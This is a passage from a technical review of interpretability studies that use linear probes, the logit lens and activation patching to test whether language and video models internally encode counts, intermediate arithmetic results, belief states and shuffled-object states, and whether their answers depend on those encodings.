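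Always answering 10 would give an average error of 5, so three of the four sets of answers are worse than a constant guess. A Cosmos probe trained on shuffled labels had an error of 6.57. On real clips, duration could be a shortcut, since it correlates with the count at 0.62. After Khoshnoodi and Bargal removed the influence of duration, the probe's predictions still correlated with the count at 0.71, compared with 0.33 for Cosmos's answers.

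Even so, the probes' readings of real clips are coarse. On clips with at least 14 repetitions, they do about as well as a probe that could detect only that a clip was in this range and always predicted 17. Such a probe would be within one repetition of the true count 43 percent of the time.

The synthetic clips have a different problem, which is that both models see only about 16 frames of each clip at the study's settings. Sixteen evenly spaced frames can show at most eight separate flashes, because each flash needs one frame with the disc visible and another without it. Above eight, a probe can still learn from labeled examples which moments of the cycle the frames show at each count, which would explain its accuracy even if the model hadn't counted anything. Too few frames can't explain all of the models' errors, though, because Cosmos's average error still rose from 2.47 at 5 repetitions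 to 4.57 at 20 on real clips with eight frames per repetition.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that the model could output whatever the probe finds, because the model's final matrix is also a linear map applied to the same activation (after normalization). But that matrix is fixed and used for every task, while the probe's weights are fitted to counting. The models' answers cluster on a few numbers. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the models' scores for the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL favored "fifteen" and Cosmos favored "eighteen".

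### Do late layers overwrite the count?

If a model's activations encode the correct count but the model doesn't output it, something must prevent the count from reaching the output. Several studies look for the cause with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token that activation makes most likely.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Venkatesh found that the favored number changes from 12 to 8 at the feed-forward block of layer 14, about seven eighths of the way through the network. The favored number entering that layer was 12 for every tested list from 7 to 15 words, so the block replaced one fixed number with another, rather than overwriting a correct count as Venkatesh concludes. Setting the block's output to zero never corrected a wrong answer. The answer stayed at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and became 16 for lists of 12 and 15.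 For 8 words, where the model had been right, the answer became 7.

The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 14 for the tested lists of 10 to 15 words. Venkatesh replaced the output of a late feed-forward block with its average over lists of ten different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 repeated words, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Each answer was within one of the correct count, which suggests the rest of the network was supplying a usable estimate. Zeroing the block worked less well, as the model still answered 14 for three of the six lengths. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words also restored the correct answer for ten words.

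Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report a similar pattern for letters within words. On questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3, models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to the 33 percent expected by chance. Probes could read letter counts from the early and middle layers, but the last feed-forward blocks lowered the score of the correct answer. However, the number of p's in "apple" follows from its spelling, so a probe that predicts it may show only that the activations carry the spelling, not that the model has counted the letters.

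Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether reversing a late feed-forward block would correct wrong answers. They multiplied the block's output by −0.5, using half of the errors to choose the layer and the other half to test the edit. The edit corrected 20 percent of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5-32B and 25 percent in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same odd-to-even mistakes. In Qwen, it also broke more answers than it fixed (182 versus 84). If the block simply hid a correct count, it should be easier to bypass. The same mistake also evidently has different causes in different models.

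### Changing the count inside the model

Dai and Fan tested more directly whether a model's answer depends on the count that a probe reads. At the last token of the prompt, they moved the activation along the probe's direction until the probe gave a different count. The answer stayed the same at almost every depth in all six models, even when the edits were large. When they copied the whole last-layer activation from a prompt with a different count, the first token of the answer changed to match that prompt in every trial. Copying only the component along the probe's direction never had this effect. That component makes up 3 to 9 percent of the squared distance between the activations for two counts.

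At the last layer, the answer instead depends on the directions the final matrix uses to score number tokens. Dai and Fan found that these directions also carry the answer when a model copies a number or looks one up in a list, so they aren't specific to counting.

In earlier layers, the stored count did affect some models' answers. Dai and Fan edited the activation at every item to match that of an item several places further along the string. If a model relied entirely on these running counts, a shift of four items would change its answer by four. At middle layers, the answer moved by 0.52 per item shifted in Gemma-4-26B, 0.43 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. The other three models' answers hardly changed. Shifts of the same size in a random direction had no comparable effect at these layers, and neither did editing only the last token. Past each model's capacity, the effect almost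 disappeared.

These edits show that the answers of three of the models depend partly on counts stored across the items. They don't show that the models use the probe's single direction, because the edits used several directions that together held most of the variation between items.

Another experiment tested whether counting can continue from a transplanted state. In gpt-oss-20b, Dai and Fan replaced the activations of a string's last eight items, from layer 8 upward, with those from a string of a different length. They then added more items. Suppose the original string has 20 items, the other has 30, and they add 5. A model that continues from the transplanted count will answer 35, while one that counts from the text will answer 25. The answer was exactly the transplanted count plus the added items in 10 of 13 cases. With slightly different settings, this happened in 9 of 20 cases in Gemma-4-26B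 and 7 of 18 in gpt-oss-120b. Writing a string's own activations back into it changed nothing.

### Can the model turn the signal into an answer?

Retraining gives some evidence on whether a count that a probe can decode is disconnected from the model's output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* asks Qwen3-8B to count the animals of one kind in a passage. Rounding a probe's prediction gave the right count 98.7 percent of the time, but the model was right 13.7 percent of the time when it had to choose among the digits 1 to 9.

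The study then retrained only the nine rows of the final matrix that score those digits. Accuracy rose to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose a digit, but it was zero when the model could write anything. Training a small set of additional attention weights raised accuracy in unrestricted answers to 83.1 percent. This result supports the second reading, because the count reached the output only after training had changed how information moves through the network. It doesn't prove that the original model already had a complete count, since the 7.67 million new parameters could have learned part of the task.

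Before crediting a model with a count it fails to report, researchers need evidence that its later layers can use that count. The evidence for Llama-3.2-3B comes closest, because replacing one block brought the model's answers within one of the correct count. In gpt-oss and Gemma-4, the stored counts affect the answer within the models' counting capacity but have almost no effect where counting fails. For Llama-3.2-1B and the video models, the evidence so far shows only that an outside classifier can decode a signal.

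Models can avoid some of these errors by writing out intermediate steps. When Ait Hou and colleagues had models list the words before giving the total, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B were right on at least 97 percent of lists. This is harder with identical items, as Dai and Fan point out, because a note such as "seven so far" doesn't identify which item in the string was seventh.

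## Can probes recover the intermediate results of a calculation?

A count is a single running value, but most calculations produce several intermediate values. To look for these, researchers choose an algorithm that would solve the task and work out the values it would produce along the way for every prompt. They then fit a separate probe for each value at each layer and token position. For column addition of 478 and 256, the values include a carry of 1 from the units, a carry of 1 from the tens, and the result digits 4, 3 and 7, from right to left. The method suits any task whose steps have exact formulas, such as extracting a number's digits in a given base.

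Comparing probe scores across layers and token positions allows two checks that a single score doesn't. The network can't hold a value until the tokens that determine it have appeared. If one value depends on another, the network should compute the dependent value at the same layer or a later one. Even if the scores pass both checks, the probe may be calculating the value itself from inputs stored in the activations.

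### Learning a weighted sum from examples

In-context linear regression is a convenient test because statisticians know exact ways to solve it. The network receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a weighted sum of the coordinates of *x*, and must predict *y* for a new *x*. The weights differ between prompts, so the network has to infer them from the pairs.

Least squares does this in two stages. If the rows of *X* are the inputs and *Y* lists the outputs, the first stage computes the moment vector *X*ᵀ*Y*, which is the sum of each input multiplied by its output. The second computes the weight vector:

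*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

Suppose the true weights are 2 and 3.

| Pairs seen | Newest pair | Moment vector | Least-squares weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1), 5 | (7, 5) | (2, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 2), 6 | (7, 17) | (2, 3) |

One pair isn't enough to determine two weights, so the first row gives the shortest weight vector that fits it. After two pairs, the rows of (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying them by the moment vector (7, 5) gives weights of 7 − 5 = 2 and −7 + 10 = 3. For a new input of (2, 1), the prediction is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. The third pair changes the moment vector but not the weights, so probes can distinguish the two targets.

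Small transformers trained on such prompts predict almost as well as least squares. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), inputs had 20 coordinates, and the trained network's normalized squared error fell to 0.0006 after 40 pairs, where least squares makes no error. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues looked for the intermediate values behind such predictions in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022). They trained transformers of up to 16 layers on prompts with 40 pairs, using inputs with four coordinates, and probed for the moment vector and the weight vector after each pair. The moment vector became predictable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, the order in which least squares would compute them. At the input layer, the probes recovered neither vector accurately.

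These probes were more flexible than an ordinary linear probe because each one learned how to average the activations over token positions before applying a linear map or a small neural network. The neural network did better for both vectors, so Akyürek and colleagues concluded that the transformer encodes them nonlinearly. However, the neural network could also do more of the calculation itself than the linear map could.

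To control for this, they trained another transformer on prompts where every weight was 1. It didn't have to infer the weights, because the answer was always the sum of the coordinates of *x*. They then ran it on prompts with varying weights and fitted the same probes, which had much larger errors. So the probes can't reconstruct the moment vector from every network that reads the pairs. But a network that only adds coordinates doesn't need to bring earlier pairs together in one activation, so the control probes may have failed because the activations lacked the raw inputs. A harder test would use a network that gathered the pairs without multiplying them.

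The two targets also overlap. The inputs and weights in this study follow standard normal distributions, so after *n* pairs the moment vector is roughly *n* times the weight vector. With four coordinates and at least four pairs, the best linear prediction of either vector from the other has

R² = *n* / (*n* + 5)

This value is 0.67 after 10 pairs and 0.89 after 40, so a moderately good score for the weights at layer 7 could come entirely from the moment vector.

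### What later regression studies found

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, made the task harder by passing *x* through a fixed nonlinear function and then computing *y* from the result with linear weights that changed with each prompt. The best method is to apply the function first and then do linear regression on the results. Linear probes suggested that the trained transformers did this, computing the function in the lower layers and the regression in the upper ones. Guo and colleagues then fed ordinary linear regression problems directly into the upper layers through a newly trained embedding. Those layers solved the problems almost optimally, which is better evidence for the division than the probe scores alone.

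In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) reduced the task to a single weight, *y* = *wx*, and trained 25 transformers of different sizes. The larger ones generally encoded *w* linearly. In smaller ones, the researchers often found no trace of it, and in some networks they found only a quadratic encoding. A network can solve the task without computing *w*. Given the pair (4, 2) and a new input of 6, it can divide 2 by 4 to get a weight of 0.5 and multiply that by 6. It can also divide 6 by 4 to get 1.5 and multiply that by the old output, 2. Both methods give 3, but only the first computes *w*.

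Even when a probe finds *w*, the network may not depend on it in a simple way. Kantamneni and colleagues edited the activations of all 25 networks to encode a weight of 0.5. The edit changed the outputs as intended in four networks, partly did so in five, and failed in the other 16. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also notes that much of the theory about these algorithms concerns simplified networks, and that it is unclear whether standard transformers learn the same algorithms.

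### Differences in a number sequence

Llama 3.1 8B learned from ordinary text rather than regression problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* gives it lists of 29 numbers in which the differences between consecutive numbers eventually repeat, but the numbers themselves don't. In one example, the list rises by 6 to 417, then falls by 8 to 409. Much later, it ends with 444 and 450, another rise of 6, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442. The intermediate values to look for are the earlier difference, −8, and the last number, 450.

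The model is less accurate on this task than its R² of 0.996 suggests. Its average error is 4.27, while repeating the last number would be off by about 5, since the steps run from 1 to 9 in either direction.

At the token for 409, a linear probe recovers the difference with an R² above 0.8 from about layer 7 onward. At the token for 450, another probe recovers the last number. The control probes swap the positions, predicting the difference at the 450 token and the last number at the 409 token. Both perform poorly, with a negative R² for the difference. The study concludes that the model stores each value locally.

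The positive finding is probably stronger than it looks, and the negative finding is probably weaker. These least-squares probes have only about 10 percent more training examples than coordinates. If the activations follow a normal distribution, this makes the squared error on new data about 11 times what it would be with unlimited training data. A measured R² of 0.8 could then correspond to 0.98 with unlimited data. But an R² of 0.9 with unlimited data would be measured as roughly −0.1, so a negative score at the control position doesn't rule out a strong signal there. The other control had little chance of succeeding, because the last number appears 30 tokens after the probed position.

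A patching experiment gives separate evidence that the model uses the difference. For 100 sequences that the model continued correctly, the researchers copied activations from the token for the earlier difference into a run on a list containing only 100s. They also copied the vectors that determine where the final token attends. From about layer 14, this raised the probability the model assigned to 100 plus the difference.

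### Before or during written reasoning

Probes can help show whether a model computed an answer before writing out its working. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?". All values are single digits, and C is a distractor. For each variable, they trained a ten-way linear classifier at every token and layer on 10,000 problems, then tested it on 2,000 that shared no equations with the training set. The table gives the highest accuracy at any token and layer in Qwen2.5-7B.

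| Variable | Steps needed | Before the reasoning (%) | During the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 17.2 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 47.7 | 100 |
| C (distractor) | 1 | 43.7 | 23.7 |

The 17.2 percent for A is about what a classifier could achieve by detecting only the operator. If all valid pairs of digits are equally common, guessing 9 for every sum and 0 for every difference is right 18 percent of the time. In a similar problem without the distractor, accuracy for A before the reasoning was between 17.8 and 26 percent in all nine models tested (3 to 34 billion parameters). This is good evidence that the models hadn't yet computed A in a linearly readable form.

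The scores for B and C are harder to interpret, because a linear classifier can do addition itself. If an activation stores two digits *a* and *b*, the classifier can assign each possible answer *s* the value 2*s*(*a* + *b*) − *s*². This value is a weighted sum of the digits plus a constant, and it is always highest for the correct sum. The problems mix addition with subtraction, where *b* needs the opposite sign, so one classifier can't get every problem right this way, but it could plausibly reach 40 or 50 percent on a model that had stored only the digits.

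The 100 percent accuracy during the reasoning needs similar caution, because it is the best result over all tokens in the reasoning, including those after the model has written the value, where the probe can read it directly. The timing is more informative, because accuracy rises a few tokens before the value appears in the text. This suggests that the model computes each result shortly before writing it.

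Kudo and colleagues suggest that the low scores for C may reflect an efficient mechanism that skips unnecessary values. But before the reasoning starts, C is almost as decodable as B. The large difference appears later, when the model writes out the value of B and never mentions C. Patching supports the paper's main conclusion more directly. After the model had written its reasoning, replacing activations in the reasoning could change the final answer, while replacing activations in the original question did not.

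### Carries and result digits

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probed for the steps of column addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of its training. Columns count from the right, starting at 0. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the digits in a column and *c*ᵢ is the carry entering it, then

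*r*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ

The result digit is the remainder when *r*ᵢ is divided by 10. The outgoing carry is 1 if *r*ᵢ is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. In the tens column of 478 + 256, *r* is 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so the result digit is 3 and the carry is 1.

The problems had two, four or six digits per number. The table compares linear classifiers with a baseline that always guesses the most common value. It averages results over layers and covers both the final model and an early version trained only on example answers.

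| Target | Token | Most common value (%) | Early version (%) | Final version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry | End of prompt | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Incoming carry | Two thirds through reasoning | 57.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Outgoing carry | End of prompt | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Outgoing carry | Two thirds through reasoning | 54.8 | 58.0 | 57.1 |
| Result digit | End of prompt | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
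| Result digit | Two thirds through reasoning | 25.2 | 19.4 | 20.6 |

At the end of the prompt, the classifiers recover carries moderately well but don't recover result digits at all. Carries are much easier to recover, so this difference doesn't show that the model computes carries without computing digits. A carry depends only on whether a sum reaches 10. With random digits, checking whether *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ is at least 10 gives the right outgoing carry about 95 percent of the time. A linear classifier could apply that rule to two stored digits, so an accuracy of 72 percent doesn't show that the model has computed a carry. The result digit depends on the exact sum and starts again at 0 when the sum reaches 10, so a classifier has to give the same answer for sums of 4 and 14.

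The training sets were also small, with 192 problems for the early version and 125 for the final one. Even 192 problems give a ten-way classifier only about 19 examples of each digit, while each activation has 4,096 coordinates. The failure here may come from the probe or the amount of data, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum at the end of the prompt in other models. Dalton also tried to change carries inside the model, but no method reliably produced the answer implied by the changed carry.

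### Belief states

In some tasks, the input doesn't determine the intermediate value. For example, when the symbols come from a hidden Markov model, an ideal predictor can't determine the current hidden state with certainty, so it tracks the probability of each possible state. These probabilities are called its belief state.

Mess3, the process researchers use most often here, has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. Each state emits one symbol more often than the other two. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes Mess3's two settings, which control how long a state tends to last and how likely it is to emit its most common symbol. In a common version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's most common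 symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

Suppose all three states are equally likely at first. After the symbol A appears, the belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next symbol is B, the update works as follows.

| | State 1 (favors A) | State 2 (favors B) | State 3 (favors C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Chance of being the next state | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
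| Chance of emitting B | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Belief after A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The second row allows for a possible move. For state 1 it is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.075 × 0.05. The last row divides each product by their total, 0.163, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In matrix form, the whole update is

*η*′ = *η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

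where *η* is the belief state as a row of probabilities, **1** is a column of ones, and each entry of *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance of moving from one state to another while emitting the symbol *x*.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every new symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller region inside it. After many symbols, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

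In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this fractal in a transformer with four layers and 64 coordinates per activation. They trained it only to predict the next symbol of Mess3, then fitted a linear regression from its last-layer activations to the correct belief states. The regression's predictions reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004. This corresponds to a typical distance of 0.02 between predicted and correct belief states, in a triangle with sides of 1.41.

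The match held when they fitted the regression to only 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all predictions collapsed to the center of the triangle. Overfitting was not a serious risk because the regression has 65 adjustable numbers for each probability, compared with about 59,000 possible sequences of ten symbols. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

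For Mess3, though, predicting the next symbol requires almost the same information as the belief state. The probability that A comes next is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state 1), and the same formula holds for B and C with their own states. A regression that recovers the belief state therefore also recovers the ideal next-symbol probabilities, which the model is trained directly to output.

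Shai and colleagues separated belief states from next-symbol predictions using another process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Before either random bit, a fully informed predictor gives even odds for the next symbol, but its expectations about later symbols depend on which bit is due. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many with the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the belief states recovered from the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities.

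That is good evidence that the network retains information it will need later. But the regression recovered the belief states only from the activations of all layers together. It then had at least 256 inputs, while there are at most 1,024 ten-bit sequences, so overfitting is a greater concern than with Mess3. The paper describes shuffled and held-out tests only for Mess3.

A network can predict well without storing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the random-bit process perfectly without storing them this way. They also note that they didn't test whether their trained networks use the belief states to carry out the updates. Later researchers ran causal tests on Mess3.

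### Hidden cards in poker

Poker is a more realistic case because players can't see each other's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. A linear probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80 percent of the time, and a small neural network probe did so about 98 percent of the time. The visible cards in the input determine the category, so the neural network probe may have computed some of it itself.

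The chance of winning depends on the hidden cards too. A neural-network probe predicted it with a correlation of 0.59, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.35. Some of the error may come from the target values, which are themselves estimated from simulations. The model also could not store a full belief state with one probability per coordinate, because its activations have 768 coordinates and a player who sees only their own two cards has 1,225 possible pairs to consider for a single opponent.

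Kamel and colleagues prove that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state. If the model stored belief states linearly, a linear probe should recover the chance of winning, but they report a result from a nonlinear probe. The signal was also strongest in the first few layers and faded in later ones. A probe that estimates the strength of a hand from the visible cards would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief about the opponents' cards.

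## Can probe scores show which algorithm a model learned?

Two algorithms can give the same answers but compute different intermediate values, or compute the same values at different layers. Researchers can therefore try to tell them apart by comparing the pattern of probe scores each algorithm implies with the pattern they measure.

Probe scores can distinguish between candidate algorithms only if the candidates imply different scores and the network stores the values in a form that a linear probe can read. Even then, the best-fitting candidate can be wrong if nobody has thought of the algorithm the network uses.

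### Keeping track of shuffled objects

Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges three objects, A, B and C, and a model has to give their order each time. Any rearrangement, or permutation, can be made by swapping two objects at a time. Its parity is even if the number of swaps is even, and odd otherwise. Moving the last object to the front takes two swaps, so it is an even permutation.

| Action | Swaps | Order afterwards | Parity so far |
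|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | A B C | even |
| Swap the first two | 1 | B A C | odd |
| Move the last to the front | 2 | C B A | odd |
| Swap the last two | 1 | C A B | even |
| Swap the first and last | 1 | B A C | odd |

To find the parity, a model only has to count the odd actions, regardless of when they occurred. The exact order of the objects also depends on the sequence of actions. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB. Both results are even, as is ABC, and the other three orders are odd, so knowing the parity narrows six possible orders to three.

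Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) compared four algorithms for this task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. The sequential algorithm applies about one action per layer. The parallel algorithm finds the exact order at a fixed layer, however long the sequence is. The associative algorithm combines neighboring actions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. This works because the effect of four actions is the effect of the first two followed by the effect of the last two. Each layer doubles the number of actions combined, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions. The parity-first algorithm finds the parity within a few layers, then works out the rest by the same doubling method.

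The table gives the number of positions, in a sequence of 100 actions, where a probe should be able to decode the exact order. The counts are idealized and exclude lucky guesses.

| Algorithm | Order readable after layer 3 | Order readable after layer 6 | Parity readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3 | 6 | no earlier than the order |
| Parallel | 0 or 100 | 0 or 100 | everywhere from a fixed layer |
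| Associative | 8 | 64 | no earlier than the order |
| Parity-first | 8 | 64 | everywhere from an early layer |

A probe for parity can separate the last two algorithms, but a probe for the exact order can't, because both algorithms imply the same scores for it. We can rule out the sequential algorithm without a probe, since a 12-layer network that used it would start to fail after about 12 actions.

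### Two algorithms in the same kind of network

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 actions for three objects and another million for five. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, two families of small language models, on 90 percent of the sequences and kept the rest for analysis. The models could generally track the objects for about 100 actions, the length of the training sequences. In every model they probed, the accuracy of the probe for the exact order rose roughly exponentially with depth, which fits the doubling method. A probe could also read parity from the early layers of some models, but in others it could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. The order of the training data alone could determine which pattern appeared.

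In the parity-first models for three objects, the probe for the exact order assigned the right answer an average probability of about one third from around layer 2. This is expected if the activations at that stage reveal the parity but not which of the three orders with that parity is correct. The average would also be one third if the probe assigned the right order a probability of 1 in a fifth of cases and one sixth in the rest, but the separate probe for parity makes the first explanation much more likely.

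Li and colleagues then used patching to check the diagnosis. They ran each model on a sequence with a changed first action and, at one layer, restored the original activations at every position up to a chosen point. If this brings back the original answer, information about the first action still lies within the restored stretch. In the associative models, the stretch they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-first models, it grew this way only when the changed action had the same parity as the original. When the parity differed, restoring a stretch of positions at a layer past the early ones gave an answer with the wrong parity, because information about parity had already reached the last token. In every case, patching and probing indicated the same algorithm.

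Other evidence is consistent with the probe results. Only the parity-first models had early attention heads that attended mostly to odd actions. As sequences got longer, these models still gave the right parity after they began to get the exact order wrong. The associative models began to get both wrong at the same length.

Li and colleagues describe the predicted patterns as necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm. Their parity-first algorithm doesn't specify how the network combines the information other than parity, and networks from different training runs stored that information differently. The probes identify a family of algorithms that share an early parity step, but not the full calculation.

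### When a failed probe misleads

At the last layer of an associative model, a probe can decode the exact order of the objects. In some of these models, a linear probe for parity fails at that layer, even though the order determines the parity.

If the activations for the six orders lie at the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd orders alternating, a linear classifier can identify each order because its corner lies farthest out in its own direction. But no straight line separates the three even corners from the three odd ones. In the parity-first models, the six orders form a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd ones at the other, so a linear probe easily separates even from odd.

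A low parity score in the early layers could therefore also mean that the network has computed the parity and stored it in a form the probe can't read. The patching results make this unlikely for the associative models, because changing the parity of the first action had no special effect on them.

### Networks that track a class of states

Some networks never learn to give the exact state over long sequences. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examines which states these networks can still tell apart. The paper describes the answer using cosets, which here are equal-sized classes of states. Each action moves all the states in one class to the same class. For example, the orders of three objects, A, B and C, can be divided into even and odd orders, and each action either keeps both classes in place or swaps them. The orders can also be grouped by the position of A,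 which gives three classes of two. If A is second, a given action moves it to the same new position wherever B and C are.

These two divisions suit different algorithms. A network can find the parity of a long sequence from the parities of its two halves, so parity works with the associative algorithm. The position of A doesn't. If the first half moves A to the second position, the network needs to know where the second half sends an object from there. A summary of where the second half would send A from its starting position doesn't contain that. A network that applies one action at a time can use either division. (Mathematicians say that the classes that allow merging come from a normal subgroup.)

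The class that a network tracks is therefore a clue to how it combines actions. In Zhang and Li's survey of standard transformers, every division they recovered was the kind that allows merging. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, passed through both kinds during training. Zhang and Li don't claim that transformers can't use the other kind, and a transformer with added feedback between positions did go through a stage of using it. They inferred most of these divisions from the networks' outputs and mistakes, not from probes.

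Zhang and Li also tested whether the recurrent networks used the class in their calculations. Six networks tracked the 60 even permutations of five objects. At one stage, each followed the positions of only two objects, which grouped the permutations into 20 classes of three. Zhang and Li found between three and seven directions that distinguished the classes, and replaced the activation's components along those directions with components from another sequence. Over the next 50 positions in the sequence, the networks' predictions followed the other sequence's class 90 to 99.9 percent of the time.

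Linear probe results matched the output accuracy of transformers trained to track the 12 even permutations of four objects, which fall into three classes of four. Over positions 17 to 100, one four-layer model gave a permutation in the right class 99.96 percent of the time but exactly the right permutation only 24.98 percent of the time, about what it would score by identifying the class and choosing at random among its four members. In three models trained this way, probes on the last layer identified the class with more than 99.9 percent accuracy but the member with only 24.85 percent, where chance is 25 percent.

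But the low score for members doesn't prove that the activations contain no information about them. In a related task, Zhang and Li found that a network had learned a feature that a linear probe identified correctly only 51.1 percent of the time. The network stored it as the product of two other features, both of which a linear probe could read. If two features are each +1 or −1, no single cutoff on a weighted sum of them separates the cases where their signs agree from the cases where they differ. The hexagon presents the same problem.

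### Counting instead of multiplying

Tracking the position of a square gives another pair of rival algorithms. The square fits on its outline in eight ways, and each token either turns it by a quarter or flips it over. A model could update the square's position after every token. Or it could count the quarter turns, the flips, and the quarter turns at even places in the sequence, because the position depends only on whether each of these three counts is odd or even. For example, a turn followed by a flip gives a different position from a flip followed by a turn, though both sequences have one turn and one flip. Only the third count differs, because the turn is at place 1 in the first sequence and place 2 in the second.

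In transformers that solved this task, Zhang and Li's probes recovered running counts with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. That alone is weak evidence for the counting algorithm, because a count is a sum over tokens and a network could represent it without using it. Patching gave clearer evidence. They took a second sequence that differed from the first in one token at an odd position and one at an even position, and copied its activations into the first run at the odd token positions only. The model's answer moved only toward what the odd change would give, as the counting algorithm implies. If each activation held the square's current position, the copied activations would have reflected any earlier even change too. In a test on two new models with criteria fixed in advance, one model met all 18 criteria and the other met 14.

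These counts are not enough for a harder task, in which the tokens *a* and *a*⁻¹ raise and lower a number *X* by 1. The token *b* adds the current *X* to a total *Z*, and *b*⁻¹ subtracts it. After *a*, *a*, *b*, *a*⁻¹, *b*, the total is 2 + 1 = 3. Four *a*'s followed by four *b*'s give a total of 16, while four *b*'s followed by four *a*'s give 0, although both sequences have two *a*'s and two *b*'s at odd positions and two of each at even positions.

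Three transformers learned to output *X*, *Z* and the net number of *b*'s, and got all three values right about 98 percent of the time over positions 17 to 100. Zhang and Li also tested them on pairs of sequences with the same odd and even counts but different totals. The models got both sequences right in 96.9 percent of pairs, so their behavior rules out the odd-and-even counting method without any probe.

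To update *Z*, a model needs the current value of *X*. Zhang and Li rescaled each activation after the second layer to the same length, then fitted one linear probe per model to predict *X*, using the same weights at nine positions. From position 16 to position 100, R² on new sequences was between 0.994 and 0.999. Probes fitted to shuffled targets did not exceed an R² of 0.13 in any model, layer or version of the test. At position 100, *X* has a standard deviation of about 7, so the real probes' typical error is roughly a third of a count. Because the weights were shared, the probe didn't need a separate rule for each position.

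The probe still doesn't show how the network stores the count. A probe with shared weights could also read *X* divided by the number of tokens so far with high accuracy. An attention head that gives equal weight to all earlier tokens produces this average automatically, and multiplying it by the position gives the count. Zhang and Li therefore say that the scores don't identify a unique code or show that a layer converts the average into a count. Equal attention could also produce the average in an untrained network, and shuffling the targets doesn't test for this.

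Next, they shifted the first layer's attention output at position 64 along the direction in which it varies with *X*. If the model uses *X* as the rule requires, a higher value of *X* should raise the predicted total when the token is *b* and lower it when the token is *b*⁻¹. The predictions changed in this way, and changed much less when the token was *a* or *a*⁻¹. The effects of shifts at two positions were also roughly additive. In all 18 comparisons, the joint effect was within 0.30 of the sum of the separate effects.

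A narrower test, of the amount that the current token adds to *Z*, failed. This amount was also readable after the second layer, but transferring from another run only the component linked to it produced less than 0.1 percent of the expected change in the predicted total. Replacing everything that later tokens could read from that position through the third layer's attention produced 64 to 91 percent of that change. Information related to the count evidently affects the answer, but the component linked to the added amount has almost no effect by itself. Zhang and Li conclude that their tests neither isolate a complete implementation of the rule nor exclude other calculations that depend on token order.

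### Hidden symbols that appear in stages

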